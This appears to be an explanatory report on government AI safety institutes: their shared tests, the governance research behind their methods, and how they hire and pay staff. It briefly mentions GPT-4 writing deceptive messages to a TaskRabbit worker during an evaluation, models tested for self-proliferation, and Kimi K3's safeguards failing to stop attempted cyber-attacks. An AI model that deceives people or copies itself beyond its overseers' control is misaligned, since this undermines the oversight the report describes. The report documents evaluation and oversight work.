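| ExploitBench, full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |

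Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards but did not need to for Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in both tests, so that finding seems secure. Its true rate of completing the attack in The Last Ones is much less certain, because one success in ten attempts gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 40%. The institutes called the work preliminary and ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 more fully once the weights were public, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot has released them.

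Britain's newer agreements mostly aim to build up other institutes. According to the Australian Government (2026), Britain's memorandum with Australia of 25 May 2026 covers joint research, support for the network, and sharing information on AI's abilities and risks. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time.

Germany was at an even earlier stage when it and Britain published a joint statement on 30 June. Its National Security Council had decided to create an institute only three weeks earlier, on 8 June. The two countries promised to share good practice on evaluation, align their research priorities and exchange expertise. In the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that the cooperation respected the powers of the EU's AI Office. Germany cannot promise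 Britain anything that EU law reserves for the EU. Germany announced a similar partnership with France in July.

Britain's ties with Canada and Japan are looser. British and Canadian ministers announced in 2024 that their institutes would work together, although Canada did not found its institute until months later. In the UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*, Britain and Japan promised to work more closely on evaluation through the network. Some cooperation now happens without Britain or the United States. For example, Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*).

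### Dividing the work or repeating it

Institutes could save a lot of effort by specialising. Few can cover every subject. Canada, for example, budgeted C$50 million for its institute over five years, less than the UK institute now spends in one. Some also have skills that others lack, as the Canadian work on Farsi showed. Companies would probably welcome specialisation because it would spare them repeated tests.

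The network's first exercise provides the best argument for repeating tests. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on the same school mathematics problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports first scores of 89.9% for Singapore, 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK. The three teams shared their code and records and traced the differences to how their software read the answers and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If Singapore had been the only tester, it would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

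Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%, but this time nobody had made an error. The American team had spent longer improving its prompts and had told the model to reason step by step. Repeating a test can therefore expose mistakes and show how much a result depends on reasonable choices by the testers.

However, repeating tests takes a lot of work. Experts from the three institutes met every week to sort out three public tests that were already too easy for the best models. Doing the same for a cyber range that takes months to build would take far more work. A sensible compromise would be for institutes to regularly repeat a small set of tests that are quick to run, so that they can trust one another's methods, and to divide up most of the labour-intensive ones. They should still repeat a labour-intensive test when a government is about to base a major decision on it.

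### Secrecy and American companies

Specialisation among the institutes works only if each can share its findings with the others. An institute that tests whether a model could help to make a biological weapon may be unable to share the questions, the answers or even the reasons for its conclusion. The joint exercises avoided this problem by using public tasks and models that anyone could obtain, and in the agent tests the participants did not name the models. As a result, the network has mainly practised sharing results that are less important to national security.

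Commercial secrets cause a similar problem. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, point out that the German institute is starting out inside two agencies with enforcement powers, one for information security and the other for the AI Act. A company might worry that what it told the institute in confidence would reach a regulator. They suggest that the institute give those agencies only general findings that do not identify a developer. Companies could have the same worry about the network, because one of its members, the EU's AI Office, can fine them. An institute that wants to keep a developer's trust therefore has reason to be careful about what it tells the other members.

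Pralle and colleagues also warn that, until Germany has built its own capacity, it will depend heavily on what foreign institutes are willing to share. Most members are in a similar position, because the leading companies are American. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A country that can test only open models may therefore learn about a dangerous ability months after the first company built it.

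In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, proposed working with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she said many countries wanted to learn from the UK institute after it tested Claude Mythos. The institute's findings are most valuable to those partners when it has early access to American models, but the White House interrupted that access a few months later. The middle powers can pool their staff, methods and results, but that would not give them access to a model that an American company had agreed to withhold.

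## What governance research contributed to the institutes

Several of the institutes' methods resemble proposals that governance researchers published between 2021 and 2025. Researchers and officials often worked on these ideas together, so it can be hard to tell who influenced whom.

### The research groups

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began in 2018 as a programme of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent non-profit in 2021. Its main funder has been Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Oxford still has its own group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

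The University of Cambridge has two centres. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk studies threats to human survival and has relied on foundations and private donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has a broader interest in AI and society, and started with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, is outside the universities but works closely with people in them.

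In the United States, Georgetown University houses the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which launched in 2019 with funding from Open Philanthropy. RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) are independent of any university. RAND gets most of its money from government contracts, although Open Philanthropy has funded some of its AI research, and IAPS relies on philanthropy. Because several of these groups share a funder and often write papers together, their agreement on a proposal is weaker evidence for it than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

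### Monitoring by governments

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the Cambridge existential risk centre and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments measure what AI systems can do and how the systems affect people, often enough to notice changes. Governments already tracked inflation and traffic continuously, but they mostly learned about AI by consulting experts when they needed them, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow and haphazard.

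Whittlestone and Clark used facial recognition as one example of a technology that governments should test continuously. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous results instead of occasional audits like these, so that officials could see which products fell short and companies would have a reason to fix them.

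Whittlestone and Clark also wanted governments to do the core monitoring work themselves. Officials could then choose measurements that suited their decisions, reuse the tools, and have colleagues who understood the technology. This describes the UK institute quite well. Its tracking of doubling times for cyber tasks, for example, is the kind of monitoring Whittlestone and Clark meant.

The UK institute's best-known activity, pre-release testing, goes beyond what the paper proposed. A footnote in the paper said that governments would not seek more information from a company than a "standard customer" could expect, and pre-release testing requires much more. Monitoring with only a customer's access would have been harder for the White House to interrupt, but it would have revealed little about Mythos 5.1, which ordinary British customers couldn't buy. The paper also gave a lot of space to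 bias and suggested that governments rank deployed systems by fairness. The institute never adopted the rankings, and ministers removed bias from its remit in 2025.

### Structured access

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, proposed that developers keep risky models on their own servers and let people use them remotely. Users would then have the model as a tool without the information they need to copy or alter it. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

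The proposal includes use controls, which determine who may use a model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from training those limits away or building their own version without them. Shevlane explained the need for both with the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers thought might produce offensive text. They published the model but withheld the code needed to generate text. Users could not run the model without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it without restriction, so withholding the code did not separate good uses from bad ones.

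The institutes get access to closed models in roughly this way, though they often need the developer to switch off the controls on how the model can be used. Shevlane also suggested that academics could study the internals of a private model remotely, which is closer to what the institutes do.

Shevlane's paper gave a name and a rationale to an existing practice. OpenAI had been offering its GPT-3 models through a controlled interface since 2020, and Shevlane used them as an early example. The paper also raised the possibility that governments could regulate who gets access, a power no institute has. The UK institute's October 2026 study of whether AI agents can rebuild biological tools tested one of the weak points in controlled access, the controls on reproduction.

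### Evaluation for extreme risks

By May 2023 Shevlane had moved to Google DeepMind. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing general-purpose models for their potential to cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Dangerous-capability evaluations would test whether a model could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations whether it was inclined to. As a cautious way to combine the results, the paper suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it misbehaved.

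"Model evaluation for extreme risks", published in May 2023, listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-attack, acquiring weapons, persuasion, deception and self-proliferation, which means spreading copies of itself. Six months later, the British institute's founding paper named all five among the likely subjects of its first evaluations. This is the closest match between a governance paper and an institute's programme. Both papers also distinguish between testing what a model can do and testing how it tends to behave.

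The match is much weaker on legal powers. Shevlane and colleagues asked policymakers to require external audits of highly capable models. They suggested that regulation or industry standards could set a minimum testing period before release, and that in a mature system a developer might need approval from an auditor or regulator before a risky training run. The UK and US institutes have none of these powers. A guaranteed testing period would have helped the British during the dispute of September 2026.

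The paper also warned that evaluations could do harm. When the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4, for instance, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues added that a badly managed test of self-proliferation "could end in actual proliferation", and advised evaluators to set up safety protocols. Researchers had described accidents like the one at the UK institute in July 2026 before the institute existed.

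### Regulating frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) had 24 authors from universities, think tanks, companies and a law firm. It argued that governments should oversee the most capable models before release as well as after it, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent the misuse of a released model, and models spread quickly. For example, when Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, users posted the weights publicly within a week.

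"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" argued that regulation would need safety standards, ways for officials to see what developers were doing, and some means of making developers comply. It described progressively stronger ways to secure compliance. A government could encourage voluntary certification, let a supervisory authority publicise breaches and impose fines, or require a licence. The licence might apply to releasing a model, much as regulators approve medicines before sale, or to developing one, since someone could steal or leak a model before its release.

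Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it might be an excessive burden on developers of 2023 models. But they also expected self-regulation to be insufficient for frontier models. The institutes have mostly adopted their proposals on standards and visibility in voluntary form, through guidance and access agreements, and have left out enforcement. Anderljung and colleagues thought this part of their proposal would not be enough by itself. Even the EU's AI Office, which can fine developers, does not license their models.

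### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the reviewer assumes that a system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a GovAI paper, explained how an AI developer might write one. It would need four parts, which they illustrated with a made-up model:

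| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | A chance of less than one in ten million a year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths |
| Argument | The model is not capable enough to cause such harm, even if it tries |
| Evidence | Results of capability tests, expert advice on dangerous thresholds, a report by outside attackers |
| Scope | Public use through an interface with monitoring, until improvements use up a set safety margin |

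The objective in the example shows why test results need an argument to go with them. If no disaster occurs in *n* years of use, the usual 95% upper limit on the yearly risk is about 3/*n*. A developer would need some 30 million years without a disaster to show by observation alone that the yearly risk was below one in ten million, so it has to reason from what the model can and cannot do.

Buhl and colleagues compared safety cases with specific rules, such as a list of compulsory tests. Rules are easier to enforce and scrutinise, but may soon be out of date. Safety cases leave the choice of method to the developer, who usually knows more, but the regulator then has to make a difficult judgement and may come to depend on industry for information. Buhl and colleagues suggested that governments could begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases, without having the power to block a release.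 The British and American institutes have no power to require safety cases.

The UK institute's *Safety cases at AISI* appeared on 23 August 2024, two months before Buhl and colleagues' paper. *Safety cases at AISI* took its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their own policies, and named GovAI as one of several research partners. Buhl and colleagues cited the institute's work as a sign of government interest. Influence went both ways, and industry and the military also contributed.

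The institute wanted to sketch safety cases for models more capable than any that existed. It argued that capability tests would be enough only while models lacked the most dangerous abilities. That November it published a template for an "inability argument" about cyber-attacks and called it a proof of concept. By February 2025 Marie Buhl was working with the institute's researchers. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues proposed using safety cases to help developers carry out the plans in their safety frameworks in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*

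The Zero Energy result makes the inability argument hard to use for cyber-attacks by the newest models. A developer can no longer say that GPT-6.2 Astra is too weak to take over a company network, so it has to argue that its safeguards work. Buhl and colleagues anticipated this shift in 2024 and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make arguments about safeguards reliable for much more dangerous systems.

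Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety engineering specialists at the University of York, criticise this work in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers build up a safety case from the start of design until they retire the system. Most of the AI literature concentrates on the moment of release and relies on not finding problems then. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because the plane didn't crash during testing.

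They also found errors in how safety cases were constructed. For example, one cyber template links evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of new cyber-attacks. A proper safety case would include an argument explaining why the evidence justifies the claim.

Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is persuasive, and the institute moved towards their view in its best-practice paper of October 2026. But they are a little hard on the earlier work. The institute's plan of August 2024 covered training as well as deployment, and said a safety case should include evidence about the company itself. The criticism applies better to the finished examples, which were narrower.

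### Who should write the tests

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin initiative, describes four arrangements for developing a test: government develops it itself, works with a contractor, gives a grant to an outside group, or leaves it to the AI company. The right choice depends partly on conflicts of interest and on who has the necessary information and skills. A company, for example, knows its own model best but has an interest in a reassuring result.

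When *Who should develop which AI evaluations?* came out in January 2025, the UK institute already used a mixture of these arrangements, so the paper is better seen as a guide to choices that the institutes were already making. Later examples of working with a contractor include Zero Energy, which the UK institute built with SpecterOps, and the US center's chemistry test with Scale AI. Three IAPS staff co-wrote the paper, and two of them, Renan Araujo and Oliver Guest, had also worked on the 2024 survey of the first wave of institutes.

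In *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) drew on nine regimes in other industries to consider who should test AI models. They recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, and said that private evaluators could do more of the routine auditing under public supervision. The UK institute follows the first recommendation as far as companies allow, but no British authority supervises private evaluators in the way they proposed.

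### The evidence for influence

Similar ideas often appear at about the same time because people are responding to the same events, so a resemblance between a paper and an institute's work does not by itself show influence. The evidence would be stronger if the paper's author later joined an institute, official papers cited the research, or officials said where they got the idea.

Career moves are good evidence of a link between governance research and the institutes. Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, co-wrote both 2023 papers while working at OpenAI and later became the UK institute's chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the evaluation paper, joined the US institute in 2024 to lead its work on AI safety. Buhl's move is a third example. These people could carry ideas into government, though Leung and Christiano also had practical experience of AI companies and model testing,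 which may have mattered more than their papers.

Official papers document a real but limited contribution from governance research groups to the UK AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published days before the Bletchley summit, set out nine kinds of safety practice for companies. In it, the government thanked GovAI, RAND, a Georgetown University research centre, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and several other groups for commenting on drafts, discussing research questions and suggesting practices. The institute's founding paper then cited the document on the value of independent evaluation.

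However, the document does not propose licensing, and it cites *Frontier AI Regulation* only in a footnote, on the point that some training data can make a model more dangerous. Six of its nine practices correspond to promises leading companies had already made in July 2023. The government described the list as a "potential menu" for companies and said it wasn't requiring any particular combination.

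The document also recommends "structured transparency", an unusual term that Shevlane traced to work by Oxford researchers and their collaborators in 2019 and 2020. Its use is reasonable evidence that officials had absorbed some of this literature. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark warned against letting industry "mark their own work", and Sunak used nearly the same words two years later, but this is much weaker evidence because the expression is common in Britain.

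The government announced its taskforce in April 2023, before either of the 2023 papers came out, so neither publication can have caused that decision. They could still have shaped what the taskforce did next. The papers' ideas were also circulating before publication. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge a workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations that Leung helped to organise in February 2023.

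The evidence that governance research influenced the US institute is weaker. In February 2024, in reply to a public request for information, IAPS (2024) advised NIST that outside testers needed enough access, independence, expertise and resources. The US institute signed its first access agreements six months later. The advice may have contributed, but an institute set up to test models would have wanted access anyway.

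### Companies, security officials and the prime minister

AI companies were already arranging outside tests of their models in early 2023. According to Shevlane and colleagues, the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release, and OpenAI and its outside testers had examined GPT-4's hacking ability and whether it could buy certain chemicals. The British institute therefore had a practical example to copy as well as a theory. The theory itself came partly from industry, since 13 of the paper's 21 authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

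The institute's early appointments also suggest that companies and other sciences had a strong influence. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced two research directors in February 2024: Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford. The institute had by then hired 23 technical researchers, and the people who designed its experiments were mostly not governance specialists.

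Other features come from national security practice. The founding paper included a promise to draw on specialists in defence and security who, unlike governance researchers, had secret knowledge of weapons. The military also supplied the definition of a safety case.

The decision to create a public institute came from the prime minister's office more than from any paper. Sunak announced the companies' promises of access, held the summit and made the taskforce permanent. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the plan would "cement the UK's position as a world leader in AI safety". Researchers could plan the testing, but the pursuit of national prestige came from politicians, and only ministers could provide £100 million in funding.

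Governance research probably influenced what the institutes test for and how they describe it much more than whether they exist. Consistent with this view, ministers took up the proposals that could work without new legislation but did not adopt licences or compulsory audits.

### Research on the institutes since 2025

More recent research studies the institutes themselves. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, says the UK institute has had more access to unreleased models than any other independent body. That may have been true in early 2026, although the US center had similar agreements. The paper is more convincing when it argues that each institute works within one country and can do little about gaps between national rules.

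*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the UK institute's accountability as adequate, citing its published evaluations, its Trends Report and the Inspect software, but argues that the change from "safety" to "security" left the people affected by AI with fewer ways to challenge decisions. This adds a democratic objection to the usual complaint about the loss of research on bias. The paper also calls the international network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal", which seems too harsh, since the members went on to agree on their first technical guidance that July.

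The institutes and the research groups also still work on the same publications. The UK institute was set up to house the secretariat of the international scientific report on AI safety, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists GovAI, RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Ada Lovelace Institute among its reviewers, along with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Reviewers had a chance to influence the report, but the list doesn't show whose advice the writers took.

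Researchers now want governments to collect far more information than Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) calls for laws that require developers to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of computer hardware, and that protect employees who report wrongdoing. Otherwise, it argues, a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing. An institute that relies on voluntary access cannot reliably prevent this, because it can test only the models it hears about. The paper also concedes that current benchmarks often miss important abilities, so a company could report everything required and still leave the government misinformed.

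## How the institutes recruit academics and governance researchers

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the British taskforce in June 2023, its parent department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April to join. Three years later the taskforce had become an institute with about 200 staff. It has hired professors, company scientists and governance researchers, often on quite different terms.

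### Routes into an institute

The table gives the usual terms in Britain for each route, though individual contracts vary.

| Route | Who usually pays | What the person may usually publish |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition | The institute | Research that the institute has cleared |
| Appointment without competition | The institute, for a fixed period | Research that the institute has cleared |
| Secondment | The home employer, often with a refund from government | Work for the institute once it is cleared |
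| Part-time post held alongside a university chair | Each employer, for its own share | University research freely, institute research once cleared |
| Fellowship | A research funder, charity or government scheme | Whatever the fellow and the host agree |
| Advisory role | The person's main employer, sometimes with a fee from government | Anything that does not draw on confidential material |

Vetting depends more on the post than on how someone is recruited. Technical recruits have to pass a criminal record check and the baseline security check for government staff. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, a counter-terrorist check or ordinary security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and developed vetting, the highest level, usually requires ten. The institute's 2025 *Strategic Awareness* advert, which offered a total of £145,000,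 was open only to people who could pass developed vetting. An academic who has just moved to Britain can therefore test models but may be unable to join the most secret discussions of what the results mean.

Nationality rules are stricter for policy staff than for scientists. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and will sponsor their visas. Candidates for other posts need Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or another tie that meets the civil service's nationality rules. An American machine-learning researcher could therefore get a job at the institute more easily than an American political scientist.

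Open competition is fairly similar to hiring at a technology company. Candidates for technical posts send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. Candidates for other posts sometimes give a presentation instead of taking a test. The institute avoids the rigid answer formats common in civil service interviews. But Peter Wallich, its former senior adviser on AI risk, argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that well-meant practices such as hiding candidates' names can make rare technical talent harder to spot. In a small field, a person's name and published work may be the best evidence of their ability.

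### Hiring without a competition

The civil service normally has to recruit through fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the institute used this power.

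The institute approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying, and an ordinary government competition took longer. Its department argued that the work was urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills. The Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people to agreed types of post without a full competition. The institute had to give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its use of the scheme. The Commission later raised the limit on these appointments and offered the approach to other organisations.

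The Commission publishes only the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above. Pay Band 2 is the grade of a director, well above most researchers, so the public cannot tell how many of the institute's scientists were hired through exceptions. The Commission also gave no figures for hiring times before and after the change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has been effective at drawing top technical talent into government, but they cite the Commission's account, so this is not independent confirmation. The growth in technical staff since 2024 is better evidence, although it does not show how many of those staff were hired through exceptions.

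### Secondments, shared posts and advisers

Secondment lets researchers work in government while keeping a job to return to. In September 2023 the taskforce announced that two governance researchers, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, would join it on secondment to develop tests of AI's effects on society. They founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs new ways of governing technology. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, first author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, had earlier been on secondment to the Cabinet Office.

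Institutes can also lend staff to one another. The British and Canadian governments planned secondments between their institutes, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* of May 2024. In February, the two governments had announced an exchange scheme that, according to the trade association techUK (2024), would fund AI safety researchers in either country to spend time in the other.

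Other fellowships place researchers directly in government. In Britain, UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, pays for academics to work part-time with government departments. In the United States, the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service pays technology specialists to work in federal agencies and Congress. A fellowship costs the host little, but the host has less control over who is available and for how long. Fellowships seem to have mattered less than direct hiring for the UK institute.

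Several professors have worked for the institute while keeping their university posts. Yarin Gal remained an associate professor at Oxford when he became the taskforce's first research director in 2023. David Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the Bletchley summit, in a role Computer Weekly called consultative. These arrangements let a university keep some of a professor's teaching and supervision, but they can also mean that a senior scientist is often away from the institute.

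Advisers give up the least of any recruits. They can usually carry on publishing, but they see less of the daily work and have less influence over it than staff do. The taskforce's first advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, and Paul Christiano, before he joined the US institute. The other members included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a family doctor who could comment on the use of AI in medicine. Bengio was still on the board in June 2026.

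### Staff, pay and budget

The taskforce at first measured its growth by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June 2023 to 50 in September, 150 in late October (Frontier AI Taskforce, second progress report, 2023) and 168 by January 2024. The measure is rather odd, since one scientist with 20 years' experience counts as much as ten with two years each. It also gives no obvious credit for knowledge of law or government, so it would have encouraged managers to hire machine-learning researchers.

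The AI Security Institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May, and it aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of that year. By June 2026, it had more than 100 technical staff out of about 200, according to its *Director AISI* advert. The rest worked on policy, operations, delivery and national security.

The taskforce said its "hardest challenge" was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. It acknowledged that it could not compete on pay and would have to compete on mission. The AI Security Institute has since raised technical pay well above normal civil service rates by adding an allowance to the basic salary. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert of September 2026 includes the full technical pay scale. The policy salaries below come from its 2026 adverts for *Strategy Lead*, *Strategy Associate* and *Strategy & Delivery Adviser*.

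| Post | Basic salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and delivery adviser | £44,620–£52,090 | None advertised | £44,620–£52,090 |
| Strategy associate | £47,355–£52,090 | None advertised | £47,355–£52,090 |
| Strategy lead | £54,415–£64,995 | None advertised | £54,415–£64,995 |
| Researcher, level 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| Researcher, level 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
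| Researcher, level 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| Researcher, level 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| Researcher, level 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

A strategy associate and a level 4 researcher start on the same basic salary, £47,355, but the researcher also gets an allowance that brings total pay to at least £85,000. A governance researcher's pay therefore depends heavily on whether the institute classes the job as technical. The institute also pays a generous 28.97% of basic salary into each employee's pension, but this does not apply to the allowance.

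Even the top technical salary is far below what the companies can offer. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, reports that many of the institute's workers turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and that some call their time there a "tour of duty". Conflict-of-interest rules can be costly too. After he joined, Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $4 billion. By May 2026 its value was approaching $900 billion.

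The institute's budget of £66 million a year is about £330,000 per member of staff, but much of it pays for things other than salaries, such as computing and grants. If technical staff earn £100,000 on average and the others £55,000, the payroll, including pensions and employer's taxes, would be around £21 million, about a third of the budget. Doubling all technical salaries would add roughly £10 million. The institute might be able to afford that, but its salaries would still be far below a multimillion-dollar offer. It probably has to rely on people who want this kind of work, as the taskforce expected.

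The New York Times puts the American center's funding for 2026 at about $10 million, compared with roughly $88 million a year for the UK institute at the newspaper's exchange rate.

### From research into government

Jade Leung wrote her doctoral thesis at Oxford on the governance of AI. She helped found GovAI, then led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI, including regulation, international agreements and safety protocols for future models. She joined the taskforce in October 2023 and became the institute's chief technology officer the following spring. Her appointment was unusual for someone trained in governance, and shows that recruits with this background were not confined to policy work.

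Leung also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, a job that went well beyond safety. When she gave it up, the AI minister credited her with a deal on AI between Britain and Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres. She left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 because of what the Cabinet Office called personal circumstances. Alongside her newer advisory roles, she now has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

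Geoffrey Irving, a technical researcher, led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before starting at the institute in April 2024. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that too few senior researchers did technical work connected to policy. He had also felt uneasy at the companies, because safety research there can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. All but one of the people he consulted thought the institute was the better choice.

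Irving expected the move to mean giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. In *Reflections on AISI*, written two years later, he called this "a bad take". He had come to think that safety teams inside companies pursue a narrow range of strategies and that there is much more room for independent research than he had assumed. This is one person's view, and he was about to start an independent research organisation, but he had worked both in companies and in government.

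Christopher Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist, joined the institute in early 2024 to lead research on AI's effects on society and was still a research director in June 2026. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* page listed Gal in March 2025, but by November 2026 the institute described him as a former research director. Krueger left after about six months to return to academic work and advocacy. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence and had a fellowship at Harvard, became a research director in October 2023. By February she and the institute had agreed to find other ways of working together, partly so that she could concentrate on her own projects. People can evidently combine a senior post with outside work, but two of these four stopped within months.

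The institute's recruitment of Leung and Marie Buhl is well documented. Buhl worked on safety cases at GovAI and then at the institute. However, two cases are not enough to tell how many other GovAI researchers have followed them.

### American hiring

The US institute gave a governance scholar a senior role sooner than the British one did. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named the institute's leadership team, which included Christiano and, as senior adviser, Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who works on ethics, public policy and technology. Reich took leave from the university for the job and later returned. By comparison, the British professors who became research directors were specialists in machine learning or neuroscience.

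Federal agencies can borrow academics under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. A professor on loan can stay on the university's payroll, and the agency and university negotiate how to split the cost. The loan can last up to two years and can be extended for two more. This suits a university that wants its professor back, but an institute that relies on loans will keep losing people just as they learn how government works.

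The center's leadership has been less stable than its British counterpart's. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that another director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026, leaving the center without a permanent head.

### The work of governance researchers

Governance researchers and people with similar skills do several kinds of work at the AI Security Institute, including risk modelling. They set out step by step how a harm could occur, so that officials can see where to prevent it and evaluators can see what to test. In its *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* advert, the institute sought someone to develop such models for AI agents and find practical ways to reduce the risks. The job involved working with national security officials, but the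 institute also offered chances to publish outside government.

Policy advice requires a different mix of skills. The Strategic Awareness team combines technical research with scenarios about how AI might develop, and briefs officials on both. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical Engagement Lead* advert, the team aims to help the government prepare for artificial general intelligence and other advanced systems. Wallich and a colleague also developed training on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. Training may have a wider effect than a briefing because it helps officials question later advice themselves.

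Irving at first spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases and the rest on wider matters, such as the statistics of evaluations and forecasts of AI progress. Over time he moved to about 20% on alignment and 80% on advising teams across the institute. The safety case team, which he helped to start, split into several teams because the risks needed different work. Companies already had defences against biological misuse that the institute could attack, but no company initially had defences against loss of control to test, and experts still disagreed about whether and how it would happen.

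Technical staff can also take part in diplomacy. In Irving's first days at the institute, colleagues asked him to check the wording of the safety commitments that companies were to make at the Seoul summit. He then attended as part of the British delegation. A machine-learning researcher could tell whether a company could carry out a promise as written, though a governance researcher might know better which promises past agreements failed to secure.

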